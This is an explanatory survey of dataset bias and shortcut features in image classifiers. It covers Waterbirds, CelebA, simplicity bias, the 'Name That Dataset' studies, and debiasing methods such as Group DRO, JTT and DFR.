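# Dataset bias and shortcut features in image representations learned with and without labels

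## What shortcuts are and why networks learn them

An image classifier is a program that assigns pictures to categories, such as species of bird or kinds of disease. Nearly all classifiers today learn from a collection of example images, and every such collection differs systematically from the world it represents. Researchers call this dataset bias. For example, people photograph ducks mostly on water, and a hospital may X-ray its sickest patients with one particular machine. The water and the machine's marks then correlate with the correct answer in the collection, although neither defines it. A classifier can score well by using such cues but then fail on a duck photographed on land.

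The standard benchmark for this failure is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto other scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training images 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers that labelled every training image correctly. On new images, they did worst with waterbirds over land. Even the best classifier got 42.4% of that group wrong, not much better than guessing, although training gave extra weight to the rare combinations of bird and background.

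These classifiers had two parts. The first was an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation. The second was a simple classifier that computes a label from the representation. Sagawa and colleagues took an already trained encoder, left it unchanged, and trained only the second part on the bird pictures. When the encoder is fixed and the second part is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, the second part is called a linear probe. Researchers use linear probes to find out what information a representation holds and to apply an existing encoder to a new task with little computation.

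The shape of the bird is a core feature, a property that defines the label of interest. The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. If a model relies on the background instead of the bird, the background is a shortcut feature. Average accuracy hides the resulting errors, so researchers group the test images by label and spurious cue, which gives four groups in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images in the training mix, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

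### Three ways to train an encoder

When training uses human labels, people first assign each image a category. The encoder and a classifier on top of it then learn together, in small steps that lower the average error over the training set. This is ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation. The encoder can learn any feature that helps lower the average error, and a background that matches the label 95% of the time helps a great deal.

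Self-supervised learning trains the encoder without human labels, on a task made from the images themselves. In contrastive learning, a common kind, the computer makes two versions of each image using random changes called augmentations, such as cropping or shifting the colours. Training pulls the representations of the two versions together and pushes those of other images away, so the encoder learns to disregard what the augmentations vary and keep what distinguishes one image from another. The encoder has no labels from which to learn the link between water and waterbirds, but it may still represent the water, because water helps to tell photographs apart. To use the finished encoder, people usually fit a linear probe on human labels, and the probe can then learn the spurious correlation.

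Self-labelling trains a network on pseudo-labels, which come from the model's own predictions or from a clustering algorithm instead of a person. In the clustering form, an algorithm groups images with similar representations, the network trains on the cluster numbers as if they were human labels, and the algorithm then clusters the images again using the new representations. This procedure can put every image into one cluster and then predict that cluster perfectly, so some methods add an equal-size constraint, which requires every cluster to receive the same number of images. If the first clusters happen to separate water scenes from land scenes, the background determines the pseudo-label, and further training rewards the encoder for using the background. Whether the clusters form this way depends on the algorithm.

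### Why the easy cue wins

In the bird example, the bird's body fully determines the label, so a classifier that used only the body would make no errors, in training or afterwards. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why ordinary training still produces classifiers that rely on the background. Much of their answer concerns how training selects among classifiers that all fit the data.

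Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of the features x multiplied by their weights w, and goes by its sign. The margin of an image is y times the score. It is positive when the answer is right. The usual loss keeps falling as margins grow and never quite reaches zero, so training goes on enlarging the weights long after the last training error has disappeared. As it does so, the proportions between the weights approach those of the max-margin classifier, which solves this problem:

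minimise w₁² + w₂² + … subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training image.

Training selects the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

A simplified version of a simulation by Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, shows how a penalty on squared weights can favor a spurious feature. The core feature is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The spurious feature is +5 or −5, and its sign agrees with the label in 90% of images. The remaining features are noise, a long pattern of numbers unique to each image. Reaching a margin of 1 with the core feature requires a weight of 1, which gives a penalty of 1² = 1. With the spurious feature, a weight of 0.2 is enough because 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the penalty is only 0.2² = 0.04.

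The shortcut gives a margin of −1 to the exceptions, the 10% of images where cue and label disagree. The classifier can correct these margins using the noise in each image. Each image's noise pattern is nearly unrelated to the others, so adding a weight vector along one pattern shifts that image's margin and barely changes the rest. In effect, the classifier memorises the image. With noise patterns of length 20, as in the simulation, raising one exception's margin from −1 to +1 adds 2²/20² = 0.01 to the squared norm of the weights. For 100 training images with 10 exceptions, the squared norm is 0.04 for the shortcut plus 0.10 for the exceptions, a total of 0.14, compared with 1 for the solution that uses the intended feature.

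The true optimum combines the core feature, the spurious feature and noise. If the noise patterns are exactly unrelated, the core feature supplies about 0.10 of the margin and the spurious feature 0.62, with noise making up the remainder on every training image. The noise in a new image contributes almost nothing. A new typical image therefore gets a margin of about 0.10 + 0.62 = 0.72 and is classified correctly. A new exception gets 0.10 − 0.62 = −0.52 and is misclassified, even though training accuracy is 100% throughout.

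By the same arithmetic, the shortcut loses its advantage when exceptions are common enough. With 1,000 images and 100 exceptions, memorising alone would add 1.00 to the total for the pure shortcut, bringing it to 1.04, slightly more than for the pure core solution. The advantage therefore depends on both the number of exceptions and how clean the core feature is. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this. A classifier that uses the shortcut must memorise more as the number of exceptions grows, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature must memorise a fixed share of all the images. In their simulations, the harm from large models disappeared once the groups were equal in size. On photographs of celebrities, where the label is blond hair and blond men are rare, widening a network reduced the training error to zero but raised the worst-group error from 25.6% to more than 60%.

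Even models with fewer weights than training examples can rely on shortcuts. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The core feature predicted the label perfectly, while a shortcut with ten times its scale agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model fitted all the training data, but it got fewer than 40% of the test examples right when they reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label.

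Holstege and colleagues generalize the argument. If the data are described by uncorrelated directions, each direction has a variance λ, which measures how widely the images spread along it. For the score to change by v when an image moves one standard deviation along a direction, the weight on that direction must be v/√λ, which adds v²/λ to the sum of squared weights. The same influence on the decision therefore requires a smaller weight in a direction where the data vary more. In the example, ignoring the correlation between the two features, the variances are 1 and 25, so with v = 1 the features add 1 and 1/25. Whitening, which rescales the representation so that every direction has equal variance, removes this advantage of high-variance directions.

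For encoders trained without labels, the most important part of this theory is that the encoder determines which features a linear probe can easily use. If self-supervised training separates images widely by background and only narrowly by species, the probe can use background more easily than species, even though no labels were used to train the encoder.

### Simplicity bias

The usual explanation for why deep, nonlinear networks learn shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. For years researchers cited this tendency as one reason networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The simplest features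 separate the classes at a single cut-off value, while features in which the two classes alternate in five or seven bands are more complex.

A well-known experiment joins two small pictures into one image. Images of one class show a handwritten 0 joined to a photograph of a car, and images of the other show a 1 joined to a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard networks trained on the joined images classified them perfectly, but all four depended on the digit alone. Replacing the photographs with random ones did not change their accuracy, while replacing the digits reduced it to chance. In a second experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time and every complex feature always did, yet the networks still used the simple one and stayed at about 95% accuracy. Averaging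 several networks did not fix the problem, nor did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed inputs.

This does not follow from the max-margin argument. A classifier that used both halves of the glued image would have a larger margin than one that used the digit alone, yet the networks learned the solution with the smaller margin. Learning speed probably explains some of the difference. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses networks in a simplified regime where the remaining error along a direction shrinks like e^(−ηλt). Here η is the step size, t is the training time and λ now measures how strongly the network responds to that direction. Cues that dominate the training set have large λ, so the network learns them first. The paper also shows that the shortcut can keep its influence when the training loss limits the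 margins, so the max-margin tendency cannot be the only cause.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that the striking demonstrations rest on partly artificial images, where it is easy to say what a feature is, and gave a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer. The number of straight pieces is also a doubtful measure. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a cue predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a model can extract it. In one test, each image showed a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label. A network favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when its colour predicted the label less well. The same preference could favour backgrounds over birds, since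 backgrounds usually cover more pixels.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively free of the bias and deeper networks were more prone to it, which seems to contradict the linear example above. The results probably differ because their artificial data had no noise features that a linear model could use to memorise exceptions.

The training rule also affects which features a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits, adding to each a pixel that revealed its class. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent, which picks up features one after another in order of strength, with Muon, a newer method that gives all directions of an update equal weight. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit for longer and did better on digits without the pixel, but when the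 pixel was bright, Muon did better. A simplicity bias therefore helps when the core feature is the stronger signal and hurts when the shortcut is. The difference between the two methods does not always hold. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that the noise from small training batches makes Muon learn features in sequence again, and when *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the glued-image experiment with Muon, the network still ignored the photographs.

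The amount of data can change which cue a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the best solution minimises L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training images, and D is the avoidable error per image in bits. A shortcut has a smaller L but a larger D than the core feature, so the network learns the shortcut until N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D, and then learns the core feature. More data is not always safer, because at still larger N the same formula predicts that the network will learn complicated cues that are specific to the training environments and fail elsewhere. The earlier list gave similar results for 100 and 1,000 images, using a different method.

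*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that simple patterns are frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. However, there is evidence that networks can still prefer a simple cue when it is the worse predictor. Besides the experiment by Shah and colleagues, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on images of textures learned from a few coarse components even though the many fine ones predicted the label better. These results do not fully separate the two explanations, because a cue that predicts the label less well may still occur more often.

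### Containing a cue and using it

A representation can contain a feature that the classifier on top does not use. The networks in the glued-image experiment behaved as if the photographs were not there. Yet *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes a linear probe, fitted to the middle layers of such networks, that told cars from trucks with 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That figure is probably too high, because the probe was large enough to have learned part of the distinction itself.

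In more natural images, the features a network learns can differ widely from those it relies on. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) finds that networks that rely heavily on backgrounds have often learned the core features well, and that refitting only the last layer on a small set of images without the spurious correlation recovers them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) finds that a specialised training method that targets the worst-performing group gets most of its advantage from better last-layer weights, while its encoder is hardly better than one from ordinary training. However, in the theoretical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

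Conversely, a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when its encoder is sound. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid a faint texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and fitted probes to seven fixed representations. One came from DINOv2, an encoder trained by self-supervision, and another from OpenCLIP, which learned from captions. They varied only how often the texture matched the object in the probe's training images. When it matched at chance level, the probes correctly classified 56.9% of test images with a misleading texture. When it always matched, accuracy on such images was 11.4%, and the probes predicted the object associated with the texture in 85.5% of cases. These figures are averages over all seven representations, so they do not show how self-supervised encoders compare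 with the others. They do show that a probe's worst-group accuracy depends on its training data as well as on the encoder.

### Inheriting, amplifying and reducing a bias

A fair test of training without labels therefore needs to compare the model with one trained on human labels for the same images, using two measurements. The first is how strongly the representation encodes the cue, which can be estimated from the accuracy of a linear probe trained to predict the cue itself (water or land). The second is the gap between the average accuracy and the worst-group accuracy of a probe trained to predict the real label. Both encoders must get the same probe data and fitting procedure, for the reason Park and colleagues' experiment shows.

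A model trained without labels inherits a bias if the cue is about as easy to predict from its representation as from its labelled counterpart's, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is about the same. It amplifies the bias if the cue is easier to predict and the gap is wider, and reduces it if the cue is harder to predict and the gap is narrower. For example, suppose the background can be predicted from the labelled model's representation in 80% of images, and a probe on that representation reaches 90% accuracy on average and 70% on the worst group. An unlabelled model with figures of 95%, 88% and 55% has amplified the bias, because the background is easier to predict and the gap is 33 points instead of 20.

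The two measurements can disagree. A representation may encode the background more strongly and still lead to better accuracy on the worst group if it also encodes the bird's shape more strongly, which is a mixed result. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can also shrink because the model has lost information about the bird along with the bias. For example, a model that scores 60% on average and 50% on the worst group has a gap of only 10 points, but it is poor at recognizing birds in general.

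## Name That Dataset: telling image collections apart

Waterbirds' designers knew its shortcut because they chose it, but nobody knows the biases of an ordinary image collection in advance. One way to check for them is to mix images from several collections and train a classifier to identify which collection each image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the same visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance.

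In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced this test as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 popular collections, described the images with simple hand-designed features, and fitted a linear classifier. The best classifier identified the right collection for 39% of new images, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Part of this accuracy is unsurprising, since some collections consisted of whole scenes and others of single objects. But when they cropped the images from five collections to just the cars, a classifier still got 61% right, against 20% by chance. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

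They also tested whether such differences matter for recognising objects. They trained a classifier on each of six collections to find images containing cars, then tested every classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which scores how well a classifier ranks images with a car above images without one. The mean score was 53.4% on the collection used for training and 27.5% on the others, but the drop varied widely. Training on Caltech-101 gave 96.9% on its own images and 26.7% on the other collections, while training on PASCAL VOC gave 35.2% and 32.6%. For images of people, two of the six classifiers did better on the other collections than on their own, because some of the other collections were very easy. A change in score therefore reflects the difficulty of the test images as well as the bias of the training images.

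Torralba and Efros listed four sources of bias: which images people select, how photographers frame them, how annotators label them, and which images serve as examples without the object. The last is closely related to shortcuts, because if all the boats are on water and few of the other images show water, a classifier can recognize boats by detecting water. To test for this kind of bias, they replaced each collection's car-free test images with a mixture of car-free images from all six collections. The car detector's score fell by 9 to 14 points for three collections, which suggests that the detectors mistook some of the unfamiliar images for cars.

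### The test on web-scale collections

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger and supposedly more diverse collections. YFCC holds 100 million images from the photo site Flickr, CC holds 12 million captioned images from the internet, and DataComp holds a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A standard network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training images without a time limit. When the standard network was trained on other combinations of three collections, chosen from six, its accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%.

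Memorisation does not explain these results. When Liu and He trained networks to tell apart three random samples from a single collection, the networks could memorise the training images, but their accuracy on new ones stayed at chance. An encoder trained only to name the three real sources also learned something about image content. A linear probe on it classified the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for an untrained encoder and 68.0% for a self-supervised one.

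Liu and He also trained a linear probe to name an image's source from the self-supervised features of a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. The probe reached 78.4% accuracy when the encoder had trained on the three collections, and 76.2% when it had trained only on ImageNet. The same architecture reached 82.9% when all of it was trained to name the source. An encoder can thus learn features that let a linear probe identify an image's source, even though nothing in the encoder's training referred to sources.

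This shows that self-supervised training retains the bias, but not whether it retains more than training on human labels would. The comparison is missing because the 82.9% network was trained on the source names themselves, and Liu and He did not include an encoder trained on object labels in this test.

They did find that encoders trained without labels have trouble generalizing from one collection to another. The six collections share no labels, so the researchers compared the encoders' loss on the contrastive task. On every collection, the encoder trained on that collection had the lowest loss. For DataComp images, the encoder trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.77, compared with 2.67 for one trained on YFCC. The masked-image task gave the same pattern with much smaller gaps, so the size of the problem depends on the training task. For both tasks, training on a mixture of all six collections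 gave the lowest average loss.

### Image size as a clue

A tiny network beats people at this task, which is odd if the task requires understanding pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the networks mostly use image size instead. The three collections differ in native resolution, the original width and height of their images in pixels. Networks usually take inputs of one fixed size, here 224 × 224, so software enlarges small images and shrinks large ones. Resizing leaves traces, such as the blur of an enlarged thumbnail. Liu and He had pointed out that a network cannot read the original size directly from a resized image, but Saleknia and Sabokrou object that it can infer the size from these traces.

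Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks that correctly identified the source dataset for 84% to 87% of images. They then tested the networks on procedurally generated textures, which contained no objects or scenes. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 made at 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. So the networks respond to image size when there is no content to go by, but this experiment does not measure how much they rely on size in real photographs.

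In a second experiment, on real photographs, shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 × 224 lowered accuracy to between 68% and 72%. This blurs the traces of earlier resizing but also removes real detail, so losing the traces may not explain the whole drop. Liu and He still got 78.4% after reducing images to 64 × 64 pixels, which should erase much of the fine trace, although they had 100 times as many training images.

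The highest scores came from what Saleknia and Sabokrou call residual images. They shrank each photograph to 224 × 224, enlarged it back to its original size, and kept only the difference between the two versions. Networks trained on these differences reached 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the photographs themselves. But the differences still contain outlines and fine textures of the objects. They probably also reveal image size more plainly than a photograph does, because a large image loses a lot of detail when shrunk and a small one loses little. The result shows that image size is very informative, but a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may use it less.

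The two papers also disagree about why accuracy rises with more training images. Liu and He took the rise as a sign that networks learn general patterns. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that more images give a better estimate of the image sizes in each collection. But their plots show that 2,000 images are enough for a near-perfect estimate, and accuracy in the earlier paper rose from 80.1% with 100,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million. A different explanation is that networks may need that many images to learn to detect the traces.

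### Clustering instead of classifying

Because a classifier will use any difference that helps, Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed a measure that involves no training on source names. They computed representations with DINOv2 and compressed each one to 20 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together. Then they sorted the images into three clusters with k-means. This algorithm looks for three centres that make the following sum small:

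Σ ‖zᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here zᵢ is the compressed representation of image i, and μ(i) is the centre nearest to it. Finally, they paired clusters with collections to maximise agreement.

Agreement between the clusters and the collections was 46.95%. A linear probe on the same encoder reached 66.91%, and retraining the encoder's final stage raised this to 85.67%. Saleknia and Sabokrou describe the clustering result as near chance and conclude that the collections differ in content far less than classifier accuracy suggests. Clustering does recover categories when they are prominent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, agreement was 81.8%, and it rose to 96.4% with the largest of the three DINOv2 models they tested. A larger encoder made no difference on the three web collections.

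"Near chance" is a bit strong for a result almost 14 points above chance. The bigger problem is that k-means splits images along the directions in which they vary most, and these need not separate the collections. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is +5 for outdoor scenes and −5 for indoor ones, and both collections contain equal numbers of each. The second is +1 for one collection and −1 for the other. If the images are split by scene, each is at a squared distance of 1 from its cluster's centre. If they are split by collection, the squared distance is 25. K-means therefore splits by scene, and its clusters match the collections 50% of the time, which is exactly chance. A linear probe can use the second number, so it classifies every image's collection correctly.

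Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a program that sharpens detail, then tested whether DINOv2 features distinguish the originals from the copies. A linear probe got 76.6% right and clustering 50.01%, where chance is 50%. They count this in favour of clustering, since it ignored a difference that has nothing to do with content. But it also means that a representation can contain information that doesn't affect the clusters, and the same could be true of a difference in content. *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally that a classifier can separate two classes that lie side by side within one cluster, and that a single class can form several clusters.

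To allow for the second possibility, Saleknia and Sabokrou varied the number of clusters from 2 to 10. They measured agreement by normalised mutual information, 2I/(H₁ + H₂), scaled to run from 0 to 100, where I is the information that clusters and collections share and H₁ and H₂ are the amounts each contains. The score was 6.6 with three clusters and 7.4 with ten, which they read as no improvement. However, the denominator grows with the number of clusters. If the clusters are about equal in size, the shared information rises from 0.10 bits with three clusters to 0.18 bits with ten, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the collection. Finer clusters therefore carry more information about the source, but still little, and ten clusters are a coarse division of everything on the web.

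Saleknia and Sabokrou accept that their measure also depends entirely on the encoder. DINOv2 learns to give similar representations to a close crop and a wide view of the same picture, and to ignore changes of colour. It may therefore discard part of a real difference in content, such as one collection having more close-ups than another. It also keeps some traces of resolution, as the experiment with sharpened copies shows, so the probe's 66.91% is not a clean measure of content.

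They repeated the clustering with ConvNeXt V2, an encoder that had first learned to fill in missing parts of images and then trained on ImageNet's human labels. Agreement on the three collections was 47.3%, against 46.4% for a DINOv2 model of comparable size. With five collections, ConvNeXt V2 scored 29.7% and DINOv2 31.4%. This is the closest the dataset game comes to comparing encoders trained with and without human labels, and it shows no clear difference. Clustering is a crude way to make that comparison, but the results suggest that a method using such clusters as pseudo-labels would only weakly reward an encoder for recognising the source.

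von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that a clustering can only be judged by its intended use. Clustering is a reasonable way to find out whether the source is a dominant theme in a set of images. To find out whether a model could use the source as a shortcut, a probe is the better tool.

### How much of the difference is content

Liu and He do not appear to have replied to the challenge. The best evidence on their side comes from an earlier follow-up that shares an author with their paper. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers on altered versions of images from the same three collections, each of which kept only some of the information:

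| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of the kind of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The captions are the most useful evidence of differences in content. A model wrote them from the images, and a text classifier identified the source dataset from the words alone with 63.8% accuracy. Captions contain no pixel-level traces of resizing. Image size could still have influenced them, for example if the model described small images less precisely, but that seems unlikely to explain the classifier's accuracy. Differences in content are therefore probably much larger than the clustering result suggests.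 Saleknia and Sabokrou criticise this work for treating high accuracy as evidence of differences in content, but they do not discuss the captions. The outlines and object maps are weaker evidence because the programs that produce them work from the pixels and may be affected by blur.

Zeng and colleagues found many outdoor scenes and groups of people in YFCC, products and graphics on plain backgrounds in DataComp, and a mixture in CC. They attribute these differences partly to how the collections were built. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users upload personal photographs, while DataComp's makers selected images that resembled those in ImageNet. Saleknia and Sabokrou found similar themes among the images that their clusters matched to the right collection.

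Native size and content both distinguish the collections, and the two are probably correlated, since product pictures on web pages may tend to be small. No experiment here measures how much each contributes to the 84.7% accuracy. A direct test would be to retrain the classifier on images chosen so that all three collections have the same distribution of native sizes.

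## Waterbirds: a background shortcut and the methods that try to remove it

Nobody knows exactly how strong the shortcuts in the web collections are, but the designers of Waterbirds set the strength themselves, by giving 95% of the training birds of each kind the matching background. The birds come from CUB, a collection of pictures of bird species, and the scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Most studies pair Waterbirds with a second benchmark called CelebA, which consists of photographs of celebrities. The task there is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Holstege and colleagues list the group sizes in their copies of the two training sets:

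| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,486 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,069 |
| Women, not blond | 71,629 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 |
| Blond women | 22,880 |
| Blond men | 1,387 |

In Waterbirds, the background is a strong clue to both kinds of bird, but in CelebA, gender is informative mainly for men, only 2% of whom are blond. Because 24% of women are blond, a classifier still has to detect blond hair, but it can do slightly better by favouring "not blond" when the face is a man's.

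Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so they barely affect the average loss that ordinary training minimises. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) lists the figures that papers in this field usually cite for ordinary training. The network is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and was pretrained on ImageNet classification. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 72.6% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 95.6% and 47.2%, so it misclassified more than half of the worst group, blond men.

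Average accuracies on Waterbirds are hard to compare between papers. Published averages for ordinary training range from 84.1% to 97.3%, although the worst-group accuracies are all close to 70%. The averages probably differ because some researchers weight the four groups by their share of the training set, while others count every test image equally. This choice does not affect worst-group accuracy.

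### Group DRO

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, comes from the paper that introduced Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If L_g is the average loss of group g, training looks for the network that minimises

max over q of Σ q_g L_g

where the weights q_g cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For any given network, this sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The only way to lower it is to improve on that group.

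The algorithm shifts the weights gradually. After each batch of images, it applies the update

q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h)

and then adjusts the network to lower the weighted loss. The step size η controls how fast the weights move, and the denominator makes them add up to 1 again. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use η = 0.01. Suppose that waterbirds on land have a loss of 1.1 and the other three groups a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the weight of the waterbirds on land would rise from 25% to 48% after 100 steps and to 87% after 300. In practice their loss falls as their weight grows, and the weight then moves to another group.

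Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Researchers also use group labels in the validation set, a separate set of images for choosing settings such as η. In the usual comparison, Group DRO reaches 91.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, almost 19 points more than ordinary training, while average accuracy falls to 93.5%.

That result depends heavily on the training procedure. A large network can fit every training image, which brings all four losses close to zero, so the weights on them hardly matter. The paper that introduced the method therefore stressed strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Yadav and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to early training. They hold the weights equal for the first two passes through the data, and leaving out this phase lowered their system's score by about 4.8 points.

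In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) reprint results from an earlier benchmark study in which group DRO did well on CelebA (89.0%) but reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds. Their method adds a penalty to the worst-group loss. They compute how the average representation differs between backgrounds for the same kind of bird, and how it differs between kinds of bird on the same background. The penalty pushes the classifier's weights away from the first difference and towards the second. With group labels for all training images, the method reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA.

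### Using a network's mistakes

Recording the background of every training image takes a lot of work. Learning from Failure (LfF), a 2020 method, instead estimates which images are exceptions to the shortcut by checking which ones a deliberately biased network misclassifies.

LfF trains a biased network alongside a second network. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The biased network instead uses (1 − p^0.7)/0.7, which multiplies each image's influence on the weights by p^0.7. An image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from images it already classifies correctly, which strengthens its early preference for the background.

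The second network uses the usual loss but gives each image the weight

W = L_b / (L_b + L_d)

where L_b and L_d are the usual losses of the biased network and the second network on that image. Suppose the second network is undecided about two waterbirds, with a loss of 0.7 on each. For the one on water, the biased network has a loss of 0.05, so the weight is 0.07. For the one on land, the biased network has a loss of 2.3 and the weight is 0.77. The exception counts eleven times as much.

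Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, has the same aim but a simpler procedure. It trains a first network in the ordinary way for a limited time and collects the training images that this network misclassifies. It then trains a second network from the start on the loss

Σ (loss on other images) + λ Σ (loss on misclassified images)

with λ well above 1. If the first network got all 56 waterbirds on land wrong and λ were 50, they would count as much as 2,800 images, more than twice the number of waterbirds on water.

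On Waterbirds, LfF raises worst-group accuracy to 78.0%, with an average accuracy of 91.2%. JTT does better, with 86.7% on the worst group and 93.3% on average, and it reaches 81.1% on the worst group in CelebA. Both methods rely on the biased network's errors being mostly exceptions to the shortcut. However, the network also misclassifies blurred or mislabeled images, and these get extra weight too. JTT also depends on how long its first network trains, because a network that trains for too long fits every image and leaves no errors to collect.

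Neither method needs group labels in training, but someone has to choose λ and when to stop training the first network. The published results use the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and computing that accuracy requires group labels for the validation images.

### Refitting the last layer

The last-layer refitting mentioned in the first section is called deep feature reweighting (DFR). It goes as follows:

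1. Train a network in the ordinary way, then keep its encoder fixed and discard the last layer.
2. Draw the same number of images from each group of a labelled validation set. Call this balanced sample B.
3. Fit a new last layer to B by minimising the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·z + b))) plus a penalty τ Σ|w_i|. Here z is the representation, y is +1 or −1, w and b define the new layer, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.
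4. Repeat with other balanced samples and average the resulting layers.

The value of τ is the one that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on a second part of the validation set. In a balanced sample, half the waterbirds are on land and half the landbirds are on water, so the background does not predict the label, and putting weight on it only adds errors.

DFR reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA in Zheng and colleagues' table, and other papers report similar figures for Waterbirds. It needs no group labels for the training set, but it uses the validation set's group labels both to fit the last layer and to choose settings, so it relies on them more than JTT does.

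A linear layer can only reweight the encoder's outputs, so if a new last layer classifies 92% of the worst group correctly, the encoder must already represent the bird's shape in a form that a linear layer can use. The original network's errors on waterbirds over land therefore came largely from its last layer.

ResNet-50 may have learned the bird's shape from ImageNet, which contains many birds, before it was trained on the biased images. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) applied DFR's balanced refitting to DINOv2 encoders without training the encoders on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% with the smallest encoder and 97.1% with the second largest. So DFR can succeed when the core feature comes entirely from earlier training on other data.

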